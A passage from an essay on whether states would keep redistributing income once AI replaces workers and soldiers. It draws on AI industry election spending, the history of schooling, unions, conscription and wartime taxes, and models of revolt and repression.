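These retreats are better evidence about influence than any of the models, and they show that an importing country may have to answer to a foreign government as well as to the companies. Its remaining option is to encourage competition. Chinese laboratories already give away strong AI models, which Wossnig reports led the download charts by early 2026. Using them would save the country's businesses money, but the savings wouldn't help pay for pensions unless the government taxed them.

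### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Most of the money has gone to super PACs and allied groups. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money directly to candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to regulating AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival group, Public First Action, supports candidates who favour more oversight and has raised $80 million, half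 of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Meta planned to put $65 million into groups working on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

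That makes about $270 million raised or promised. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), the money on OpenAI's side comes from an executive and investors, and the AI companies stress that they are independent of the groups. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political funds in 2025, according to Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026). Pigman also reports that Amodei lobbied in person, visiting Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending Nvidia's powerful chip technology to China.

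The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost. These figures come from Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In Montana, a Republican candidate lost by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent.

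Neither defeat shows that the money decided the result. Bores also had AI money on his side, and groups like these have reason to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Leading the Future's ads often don't mention AI, which suggests that its strategists don't expect to win votes by promoting what the industry wants. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. As of February, the Trump administration had repeatedly tried and failed to ban state AI regulation. But election results could also understate the effect, because a legislator who saw what happened to Bores and quietly dropped a bill would not appear in any spending record.

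The campaigns also provide little direct evidence about redistribution, because both networks are fighting over regulation. The companies oppose each other on regulation, which limits their combined influence, but they might unite against a tax that took most of their profits. Amodei has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from AI models, but a company could easily accept that and still resist Wossnig's 10%. The spending does suggest that Lindblom's automatic punishment isn't enough to protect the companies, since they would have less reason to spend $270 million on campaigns if governments already had to give them what they wanted.

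### What companies need from governments

AI companies also depend on governments. They need planning permission, connections to the power grid and courts that punish model theft. Public agencies are also large customers. In 2026 the United States lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a video published with Baeza Garcia's article. A government that controls where a company can sell its best products has leverage over that company, even if the government needs its taxes.

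Governments can also make it more expensive for AI companies to leave. Faivre and Cen report that large data centres in Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The regulator introduced this rule to protect other customers from the cost of unused power lines, but it also means that a company can't abandon a data centre without paying. Taxing AI companies may also be easier than regulating them, because tax bills can pass Congress by a simple majority through a special budget procedure, while most regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

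Governments have taken large shares of concentrated profits before. Oil-producing countries nationalised their fields in the 1970s, Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and Britain took about £5 billion from its privatised utilities in a one-off tax in 1997. These companies' main assets were in the ground or attached to it. A government could also seize a data centre, but the engineers could emigrate and the company might have copies of the model abroad. The United States has the best chance of overcoming these problems, because most of the leading companies, their owners and much of their staff are there. A country that only imports AI can threaten to close its market, but its own businesses would suffer if it did.

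Citizens hold none of these powers directly. A government strong enough to take most of the profits from AI would have less to fear from the companies, but if Andersen and Ross are right about oil, it might also find it easier to ignore its population.

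## Whether needing workers and soldiers made states more generous

Governments have needed their citizens' work and military service as well as their taxes. Between about 1850 and 1950, the governments of Europe and North America put most children in school, accepted trade unions, sent millions of men to war and built much of the modern welfare state. Armies have since shrunk and unions have lost members. If governments were generous because they needed workers and soldiers, their generosity should have risen and fallen with that need.

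### Schools for skilled workers

Drago and Laine expect a state to stop paying teachers once its revenue no longer depends on what people can do. Galor and Moav (2006) similarly argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that employers in the past backed public education because they needed it to protect their profits. As factories added machinery, each extra machine added less profit unless workers had the skills to use it.

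But no single employer wanted to pay for the lessons. Suppose teaching a worker to read costs 10 and earns whoever employs him an extra 15. If half the workers leave for a competitor afterwards, a factory that pays for lessons gets back only 7.50 per worker on average, so it doesn't pay for them. If a tax makes every factory pay, each spends 10 per worker and gains 15. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who set up schools would do so "that others may reap the benefit".

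The timing in England fits this theory fairly well. Early mills could run on illiterate labour, and in 1841 fewer than 5% of male workers had jobs that strictly required reading. The state spent almost nothing on educating workers. After British manufacturers dominated only 10 of the 90 classes of exhibits at the Paris Exhibition of 1867, employers began demanding better schools. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

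Parliament passed the main education act in 1870, 14 years before working men became the majority of voters in most industrial counties. Galor and Moav conclude that poor voters didn't force the change. But many urban workers had gained the vote in 1867, and the politician Robert Lowe said at the time that the country's "future masters" would have to learn their letters. Politicians may have wanted voters who could read, whether or not industry needed literate workers.

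Galor and Moav's statistical test uses a 1902 vote in parliament on an act that created state secondary schools. Members from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it. Once Galor and Moav account for each member's party, the effect shrinks by more than a third and is significant only at the 10% level. Accounting for party may remove too much of the effect, since those counties also elected fewer Liberals, who mostly opposed the act. But the data can't show whether members were responding to employers or to their workers. The vote is also weak evidence about how mass schooling began, because most children were already in primary school by then.

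The United States fits the theory poorly. Local communities paid for American schools, and Galor and Moav accept that employers had little reason to lobby for them, because a worker educated in one county could take a job in the next. Enrolment in public secondary schools still rose 70-fold between 1870 and 1950, so parents and local voters could evidently build schools without much pressure from employers. But they did so partly because office and factory jobs rewarded education, and AI could remove that reason too.

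### Schools for obedient subjects

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that states built mass schooling mainly to teach obedience, after violent uprisings had frightened the people in charge. The evidence includes Prussia, which made primary school compulsory in the countryside in 1763, when it had hardly any industry, and England, which industrialised first but was behind most of Europe in primary schooling. Frederick II of Prussia wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals that they would "neither steal nor murder", but not so much that they would leave for the cities to become clerks.

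Paglayan assembled primary enrolment figures for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015. In the long run, a civil war raised enrolment by 11.2 percentage points, from about 20% before the war. Because a civil war could change many other things, Paglayan also compared provinces within Chile. After the civil war of 1859, the government expanded primary schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. Politicians' arguments before and after the war suggest that they had come to believe schools would improve the moral character of the poor and prevent another war, rather than that they were making a concession to the rebels.

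Galor and Moav accept that early schooling served religion, social control and military efficiency. They claim only that industry's demand for skills drove the great expansion after about 1850. That demand therefore explains the growth of schooling in late Victorian England better than in Prussia or Chile. Poor voters play little part in either account, since most children in Europe and Latin America were in primary school before their countries became democracies.

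If Paglayan is right, governments built many schools more because they feared revolt than because they needed workers. Eibl and Hertog found a similar pattern in oil states, although they think those rulers wanted to buy loyalty rather than to teach obedience. A government with either motive could keep its schools open after AI had replaced most workers. But a government that mainly wants obedience doesn't need to teach children much, and Paglayan thinks this motive helps explain why schooling so often fails to reduce poverty.

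### Strikes and the welfare state

An employer usually replaces a worker who strikes alone. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi argued that workers won the welfare state by acting together. Their unions could shut down factories and ports, and supplied labour parties with money and members. Those parties then won elections and passed laws on pensions and sick pay. In Sweden the Social Democrats governed almost without a break from 1932 to 1976, and strikes became rare. Korpi took the decline in strikes as a sign of workers' strength, because they could now get through parliament what they had once had to strike for.

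In a 1989 study, Korpi compared sick pay in 18 rich countries since 1930 and found that workers had stronger rights where left-wing parties had held more power in government. In a 2003 study, he and Joakim Palme looked at cuts to sick pay, unemployment benefits and compensation for work accidents in 18 countries between 1975 and 1995. Large cuts were less likely when left-wing parties were in government.

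These studies show that organised political power mattered, but they can't separate the effect of strikes from that of votes. If votes mattered most, people who lost their jobs would keep their main source of influence. But they might find it harder to use, because unions recruited many voters at work.

Some welfare programmes came before unions were strong. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, feared what the socialist movement might become. He banned socialist organisations in 1878, then introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, hoping to draw workers away from socialism. Employers sometimes wanted social insurance too. The political scientist Peter Swenson argues that Swedish employers, short of labour after the Second World War, preferred state benefits because they were tired of outbidding each other with company benefits. If so, the need for workers made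 the state more generous without workers having to strike.

### Soldiers whom rulers could replace

For centuries, rulers needed soldiers but did not treat them well. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, describe how recruiters in early modern Europe looked for men poor enough to accept very low pay, and how armies used extremely severe punishments to stop them from deserting. Rulers also hired foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers and, in several battles of the Thirty Years War, more than four-fifths of the men under Swedish command. Refusing to serve gave soldiers little leverage while rulers could find replacements elsewhere.

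Onorato and colleagues argue that railways made mass armies possible. Before trains could supply it, an army of millions would have eaten all the food within reach and starved. They collected data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that the share of the population under arms in wartime rose by about 2 percentage points after 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in a war. The share averaged 1.7% in the nineteenth century and 3.4% in the twentieth, and peaked at 16%. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army.

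States could not fill armies of that size with foreigners and the destitute. For most of the nineteenth century, a rich Frenchman could pay someone to serve in his place, until France abolished the practice in 1872. Austria made conscription universal in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites then had to make ordinary people willing to fight, so they took less for themselves, provided more public services and promoted a shared national identity.

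Missiles and guided bombs later made mass armies less useful, because a country could destroy a target without moving a large army close to it. After 1970, the share of people under arms in wartime fell back to roughly its level before the railways. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and may have bought missiles because they already wanted smaller armies. Still, the decline of mass armies is the best historical example of machines reducing a government's need for its people, and it gives some idea of what happens afterwards.

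### Conscripting the rich man's money

Britain's top rate of income tax rose from about 8% in 1914 to more than 50% in 1918, and the American top rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) attributes increases like these to mass mobilisation. Governments were forcing poor men to risk their lives while the rich often stayed at home and profited from the war, so people demanded that the rich pay more of its cost. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2012), which covers two centuries of inheritance taxes, found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised them and little evidence that extending the vote did.

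An alternative explanation is that governments needed the money. War left some of them with debts of more than 150% of GDP, and *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) shows how debt alone could lead politicians to tax the rich. A 1% tax raises 100 from someone who earns 10,000 and only 5 from someone who earns 500, but each has only one vote. In a very unequal country, a party that has to raise revenue will therefore usually lose fewer votes by taxing the rich.

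To separate the two explanations, Tchaouchev used the home addresses of more than 839,000 British soldiers who died in the First World War. The whole country shared the war debt, but some constituencies lost many more men than others. Where the death rate among conscripts was one percentage point higher, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points more of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. Members of parliament from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to support progressive taxes (those that take a larger share from higher incomes), and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Debt probably mattered too, and Tchaouchev doesn't claim otherwise.

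This is good evidence that military service led to redistribution, but not quite in the way the AI argument requires. These votes took place after the war, when the soldiers who had died could no longer put pressure on the state by refusing to fight. Their families and neighbours, though, could vote and had a strong claim to fair treatment. War deaths didn't always help the left, either. Tchaouchev cites research which found that German areas with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

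If fairness was the main mechanism, an automated army would deprive people of an argument for taxing the rich as well as a form of leverage. People who lost their jobs to AI might make a similar argument. Tchaouchev mentions survey experiments in which people became more willing to tax the rich after reading about government policies that had favoured the rich. If a government gave AI companies cheap power and land, or protected them from competition, people could point to many such policies.

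Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to stop it. If AI makes its owners much richer before anyone tries to tax them, they could have the resources to block those taxes.

### War and social spending

High taxes on the rich can pay for tanks as easily as for pensions, so Scheve and Stasavage's evidence doesn't by itself explain the welfare state. The political scientist Herbert Obinger and his co-authors have studied the link between war and the welfare state more directly, and they describe different effects before, during and after a war.

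Governments preparing for war want healthy recruits. British recruiters rejected as unfit a large share of the men who volunteered for the Boer War. Parliament then authorised school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. During a war, governments make promises to keep up morale, as Britain did with the Beveridge Report of 1942, a plan for social insurance that became the basis of its post-war welfare state. Afterwards they have to deal with widows, orphans, refugees and disabled veterans. Obinger and Carina Schmitt found that countries hit harder by the Second World War spent more on social policy in the following years.

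Only the first two effects depend on the government needing soldiers, since disabled veterans can no longer serve. The third effect shows governments responding to need or gratitude, or to the votes of people who felt them. An AI that fought wars would not remove any of these, though it would presumably leave fewer veterans to feel grateful to.

Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's most generous welfare states, so mass casualties in war can't have been necessary for redistribution. But Sweden did keep a large conscript army, so its government needed soldiers.

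### What happened when armies and unions shrank

The decline of conscription and unions offers a partial test of premise 2. The table gives approximate figures, mostly from the OECD, for four countries. The spending figures include pensions, health care and benefits but not schools. The 1980 figures for Germany cover only West Germany.

| | Conscription ended | Union members among employees, 1980 and 2019 | Top income tax rate, 1980 and 2019 | Public social spending as a share of GDP, 1980 and 2019 |
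|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | 50% → 24% | 60% → 45% | 16% → 20% |
| United States | 1973 | 22% → 10% | 70% → 37% | 13% → 18% |
| France | 2001 | 18% → 10% | 60% → 45% | 20% → 31% |
| Germany | 2011 | 35% → 16% | 56% → 45% | 22% → 26% |

Leverage fell on both measures after 1980, but total social spending rose in all four countries even as unions weakened.

Top tax rates did fall. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, reports their view that progressive taxes came under pressure as memories of the world wars faded. The timing of the cuts doesn't closely match the end of conscription. Britain still taxed the highest salaries at 83% in the late 1970s, almost two decades after it stopped conscripting men, while Germany cut its top rate years before it suspended the draft. Governments also had other reasons to cut taxes, including competition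 for investment and a new enthusiasm for markets.

Higher spending doesn't prove that governments became more generous. Populations grew older and health care became more expensive, so a government could spend more while offering each person the same or less. Korpi and Palme found many large cuts to benefits for people who were sick or out of work. Pensioners did better, though they don't work either, so the need for labour is unlikely to have protected them.

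The simplest explanation for the spending figures is that voters wanted insurance against illness and old age, and rich economies could afford it. On this view, the leverage of workers and soldiers was never the main cause, and wars and strikes only affected when the insurance came. This explanation fits American high schools and the Swedish welfare state reasonably well. It fits the tax increases of the world wars less well, because the extension of the vote doesn't seem to explain them.

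Leverage may instead have created institutions that survived without it. A study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served made taxes more progressive, and that the effect did not vanish when the wars ended. Oman's schools and clinics likewise outlasted the rebellion that prompted them. However, the later fall in top tax rates suggests that an institution can survive for decades and still weaken. Social programmes may last longer than high taxes on the rich because far more people would notice losing them.

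People may also have kept enough leverage. Only about a tenth of French employees belong to a union, yet union agreements cover nearly all of them, and strikes in 1995 forced the government to drop a plan to reform public-sector pensions. About 70% of working-age people in the OECD now have a job, close to a record, and most governments still depend on taxing their wages. Skilled workers also became more valuable to the economy as armies had less use for conscripts. The need for soldiers hasn't disappeared either. Sweden ended conscription in 2010 and decided to bring it back seven years later because too few people were volunteering.

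We can't tell from the evidence how much each explanation contributes. The first two make it more likely that redistribution would survive AI. If the third is right, the record since 1980 offers almost no reassurance, because AI could remove the leverage that people kept. The third explanation is hard to rule out, since in every case the government stopped needing one kind of service but still needed others. A young man the British army no longer needed in 1961 could work in a car factory and pay income tax. When the factory closed, his daughter could become a nurse, and the government would struggle to run its hospitals if she and her colleagues went on strike. Transformative AI could replace soldiers, car workers and nurses within a much shorter time.

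Every government in this history needed most of its workers, but also had some citizens whose work it didn't need. Rich countries spend large sums on people with severe disabilities who will never have a job, pay income tax or serve in an army. Governments therefore support some people for reasons other than the work, taxes or military service those people provide. But these people have relatives who work and vote, and many taxpayers know that an accident could leave them needing the same help.

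## The threat of revolt and the cost of repression

People who no longer work, pay taxes or serve in the army can still riot, and a government may pay them not to, as Oman's sultan did when rebels threatened to overthrow him. If fear of revolt is enough to keep redistribution going, people could lose their jobs to AI and still keep their pensions. But AI may also give governments police and soldiers that never refuse an order, and governments might then no longer fear revolt.

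### How much an elite has to pay

The best-known model of redistribution under threat of revolt is in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000). A rich elite controls the government, and a poor majority decides whether to revolt. A revolt destroys part of the economy, the majority shares what is left, and the elite loses everything. The elite will therefore pay as much as is needed to prevent a revolt, but no more.

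Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, and the majority earns 30 while the elite gets 70. A revolt would leave the majority with 40 a year, because the fighting would destroy the rest. The elite must transfer 10 a year to the majority to make revolt pointless.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can't use force to stop a revolt. Automated police and surveillance would make revolt less attractive, since more people would get hurt and the attempt would be more likely to fail. If this lowers the value of revolt from 40 to 25, the majority is better off keeping its 30 in wages, and the elite needn't transfer anything. But AI may also cut the majority's wages to 10, and people would then revolt unless the elite gave them 15.

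| | Majority earns | Revolt is worth | Transfer needed | Majority lives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Stronger repression only | 30 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| Lost wages only | 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 10 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Lost wages increase the transfer and stronger repression reduces it. When both happen, the transfer is 50 percent larger than before automation, and official statistics would show the government redistributing more than ever, but the majority's living standard has fallen from 40 to 25.

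Lost wages also give the elite more reason to pay for repression. Repression of this strength saves the elite 10 a year while the majority earns 30, and 15 once wages have fallen to 10. Repression strong enough to make revolt worthless would save the elite 30 and leave the majority to live on 10.

Economic growth could help the majority, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a revolt captures a share of the whole economy. If output tripled and a revolt were still worth a quarter of it, the elite would have to transfer 65. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that some assets are harder to seize than others, and AI may be one of the harder ones. Rebels can occupy farmland and work it themselves, but a captured data centre may be little use to them if its owners have moved the models abroad. There would be even less to capture in a country that imports its AI, like the one Wossnig simulated.

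### Why nobody believes the promise

The example above assumes that people could revolt in any year, but usually they can't, because a revolt needs many people to act at once. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, attributes changes in the threat of revolt to changes in people's ability to act together. For example, a lost war or a slump may bring crowds into the streets who have gone home a year later.

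This creates a commitment problem, meaning that the elite can't make a believable promise because it will later be free to break it. Suppose the majority can revolt in only one year out of five. It expects transfers only in that year, because the elite has no reason to pay in the other four. To match an extra 10 every year, the transfer in the dangerous year would have to be about 50 (ignoring that people prefer money sooner). If the government can collect at most 25 from the elite, it can't pay that much. It could promise to spread the payments over five years, but the majority would know that the payments would stop once the threat of revolt had passed.

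The elite can solve this by giving the majority the vote. The majority then taxes the elite 25 every year and lives on 55, which is better than the 40 it would get from a revolt. The elite keeps 45 instead of losing everything.

A majority that can revolt more often is less likely to get the vote. If it could revolt every other year, a transfer of 20 in those years would be enough to prevent a revolt, and people would trust that the payments would continue because the threat would keep returning. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance while its old elite stayed in charge. German men could vote for a national parliament from the 1870s, but the parliament couldn't appoint ministers, so their votes gave them little control over the government.

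The vote also fails to prevent revolt if there is little to tax. Suppose the elite can move its profits abroad and the government can collect only 5. Voters would live on 35 and would still prefer a revolt. AI profits may be hard to tax, so even an elite that fears revolt might not be able to offer enough to prevent it.

The commitment problem would be worst just before a government finished automating its police and army. If people expected to lose the ability to revolt next year, they would have no reason to believe any promise about the years after that. They might revolt while they still could, even if the government meant to keep paying them. The right to vote or a constitutional guarantee would reassure them only if the government couldn't take it away afterwards.

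Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't withdraw the vote once it has granted it, because voters form parties and become hard to exclude. But their own history of France contains an exception. The revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, and in 1850 the government took it away from 2.8 million of them. Automated repression would make it easier to do this again.

Elites have sometimes given people assets instead of votes. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communism. A farmer who owns land doesn't need a government payment every year, so land redistribution is harder to reverse when the threat has passed. Both countries became relatively equal long before they became democracies.

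### What frightened elites did

Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had been breaking out for two decades. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s parliament rejected further reform because most members saw no need for it. In 1867, after a sharp economic slump and a riot in Hyde Park, parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

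British taxes then rose from about 8% of national income in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the wider vote, but taxes also rose steeply during the First World War for other reasons. Aidt found in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that governments in Western Europe spent more per person as more people gained the vote between 1820 and 1913. The link with tax revenue was less consistent, and further tests suggested that the vote may not have caused it.

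Historians can usually find a riot before a reform, so examples like Hyde Park don't prove much. A better test needs a measure of how frightened the elite was. In a study of Europe from 1820 to 1938, *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) used revolutions in other countries as that measure, because they alarm a government and encourage its opponents even if nothing has changed at home. One extra revolutionary event in Europe was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform. That would raise a 10% chance of reform in a given year to about 16%.

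Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that the link was stronger between countries that were close together or spoke similar languages, and that there was a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. We would expect this if news of revolutions caused the reforms. But revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, and some politicians may have extended the vote because they had come to believe in it. Aidt and Jensen tried to account for changes in ideas, along with income, education, war and inequality. They calculate that unmeasured causes would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

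Women's suffrage doesn't fit the theory, because women gained the vote without posing much threat of revolt. *Conquered or Granted?*, a global statistical history, finds that governments gave poorer men the vote in response to revolutionary threats, but that women mostly got it because parties hoped to win their votes.

The Russian Revolution of 1917 provides a test of how the threat of revolt affects redistribution itself. In 1919 the Bolsheviks founded the Communist International to spread revolution abroad, and labour movements from many countries sent representatives to its first meeting. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2023) treated this representation as a sign that a country's elite faced a credible threat at home. Countries under greater threat expanded social policies more than others, and some of the differences lasted for decades. Rasmussen and Knutsen describe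 the main concessions as shorter working hours and more generous social benefits for urban workers.

A labour movement strong enough to send someone to Moscow might also have won shorter hours through strikes and elections, so the comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of fear. Rasmussen and Knutsen therefore also used Norwegian archives to trace how the elite's view of the threat changed and what the elite conceded. Nearly all Norwegian adults could already vote, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the threat of revolt stops mattering once the majority has the vote, because voters already take as much as they can. Norway's concessions suggest that fear of revolt can add to what voters get from elections alone.

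The lasting differences are also encouraging, because the model predicts that an elite will stop paying when the threat ends unless something forces it to continue. The differences may have lasted because people defend benefits they already have, or because the threat lasted longer than it seems, since the Soviet Union existed until 1991. If the threat did last, the benefits are not evidence of what happens when elites have nothing left to fear.

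Fear of revolt is a poor explanation for why some rich countries redistribute more than others today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) reports that in 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had almost identical coefficients for market income, between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and transfers, the American figure was 0.395, the British 0.366 and the Finnish 0.273. In Ova's model, elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent revolt. If so, Finnish elites must fear revolt far more than American elites do, which seems unlikely. Finland fought a civil war against socialist revolutionaries in 1918, however, so an old threat may explain part of the difference.

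### Soldiers who can refuse

No ruler can put down a revolt alone. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on crowds protesting against bread shortages and the war. The next day, a regiment that had taken part in the shooting mutinied, and tens of thousands of other soldiers joined it. The tsar abdicated within a week.

Soldiers who refuse to suppress a protest don't always stop it. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, found other commanders and crushed the protests. A soldier who refuses alone risks prison or death, but if most soldiers refuse at once, too few are left to punish them. The ruler can't be sure which will happen, so he has to keep soldiers and police content. They have parents who draw pensions and children at school, so cutting pensions and schooling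 for everyone would anger them too, which gives the rest of the population some protection.

Automation could weaken this protection long before it removes every human from the chain of command. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 soldiers and police to control the capital and keeps them loyal with a bonus of 1,000 each, at a total cost of 100 million. If 500 people could do the same job with automated forces, he could pay each of them 50,000 and save three-quarters of the money. He could also choose people with no ties to the crowd. But each of the 500 could do him far more damage by changing sides, so he would have more reason to fear a coup, though a coup wouldn't necessarily help anyone outside the 500.

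A similar change could make elites less willing to share power in the first place. In Aidt and Jensen's version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which adds repression, an elite that faces a serious threat extends the vote only if repression would cost it more than democracy would. AI could make repression cheaper by automating the forces that carry it out. If most income went to the owners of AI, they would also have more to lose from a majority that could tax them.

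von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and asks what AI would do to each cause. He expects automation of work and growing inequality to be the greatest danger to democracy, with automated armies and cheaper repression adding to it. Governments would no longer have to offer political rights in return for military service. Surveillance would make it easier and cheaper to head off a revolt, or even a peaceful protest. AI could also help dictators with an old weakness, which is that a central government like the Soviet Union's couldn't process enough information to run a complicated economy well.

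Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt did much to create democracy, though. He points out that countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO air support to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government fears its people. Petrograd's crowds won because the soldiers joined them. Aidt and Jensen's evidence on revolutions abroad is a more direct test of the theory. If fear did matter, von Knebel's argument about repression is more worrying than he suggests.

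He also considers the possibility that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside the state within two decades. Governments might then have to keep appeasing their people. This would be a terrible way to protect pensions, because terrorists and criminals could get the same weapons.

His paper reviews existing research and makes forecasts based on it. It doesn't test whether automated forces have made any government less generous, and it couldn't yet, because every government still relies on human soldiers and police. He has firmer evidence for his warning about how democracies end. He cites research finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid a complete breakdown once they start to become more autocratic.

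### Whether people could still organise

AI may help a government's opponents too. A small group could use it to translate its appeals, plan a campaign or check official figures, work that used to take paid staff. The people who lose their jobs may also be unusually good at organising. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to resist than workers displaced by earlier machines. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. They could do so because studios still needed their work, but people whose work nobody needs would have to find another way to apply pressure.

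Jedlička mainly objects that writers on gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without fighting back. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off. They describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice the loss and reverse it. Jedlička expects large conflicts between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has excluded, perhaps before the technology is fully developed, because people act on what they think is coming. He also expects outcomes to vary by place. The European Union, with its long tradition of job protection and social insurance, may absorb the shock more peacefully.

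He is right that Kulveit and colleagues assume too much. Their argument needs to show, among other things, that automated security could hold off a revolt. But his historical examples don't show that resistance succeeds. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, failed to stop the machines, and so did the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Acemoglu and Robinson include both movements in the unrest that frightened parliament into passing the Reform Act of 1832, but the act gave the vote mainly to the middle class and left out most of the rioters.

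Resistance would also have to come early enough. Ova argues that people revolt only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and only before they get used to being poorer. Research on happiness suggests that half of the sense of loss fades within 1.4 to 3.1 years. On Ova's assumptions, revolt stays possible for about three times as long, or roughly four to nine years. These figures come from an independent researcher's model and are only as reliable as its assumptions, though several revolutions did follow a shock within a few years. If the model is roughly right, a slow decline is safer for a government than a sudden one. A basic income that replaced people's wages at first and then fell a little further behind each year might never provoke a revolt.

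People also need to know that others will join them. In a city square, everyone can see the crowd and knows that everyone else sees it too. Someone who reads about a grievance in a personalised news feed doesn't know how many others have read the same thing. Ova concludes that personalised media make revolt less likely, because a million people can be angry without knowing about each other. This is probably too strong, since Egyptians used Facebook to organise the protests that brought down their president in 2011, and anyone can use a feed to announce the time and place of a protest. But governments can read these announcements too, and AI would help them read all of them.

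We don't know whether governments or their opponents would gain more. A government has more money, computing power and legal authority, and it needs to find only a few organisers, while the organisers must reach a large crowd. But a government that can find its critics still needs someone or something to act against them. Better tools for organising would therefore help people most while soldiers and police could still change sides.

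### Paying people to be customers

Owners of AI companies might support redistribution even if they had no revolt to fear, because they need customers. If everyone loses their wages to machines, the argument goes, nobody will be able to buy what the machines produce, so the owners will have to give people money.

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models an economy in which the owners of advanced technology, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all the political power. In the model, AI replaces skilled workers, so everyone else earns only an unskilled wage. People buy the most necessary goods first, then luxuries if they have money left.

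Suppose each worker earns 10 and every good costs 1, half of which is profit. Workers can afford the ten most necessary goods. If the government then taxes profits at one-third and pays the money out as a basic income, each worker has 2 more to spend, enough to buy the eleventh and twelfth goods.

| Per worker | No tax on profits | Tax of one-third on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 0 | 2 |
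| Goods each worker buys | 10 | 12 |
| Profit kept by the maker of the 5th good | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Profit kept by the maker of the 12th good | 0 | 0.33 |
| Profit kept by all owners together | 5 | 4 |

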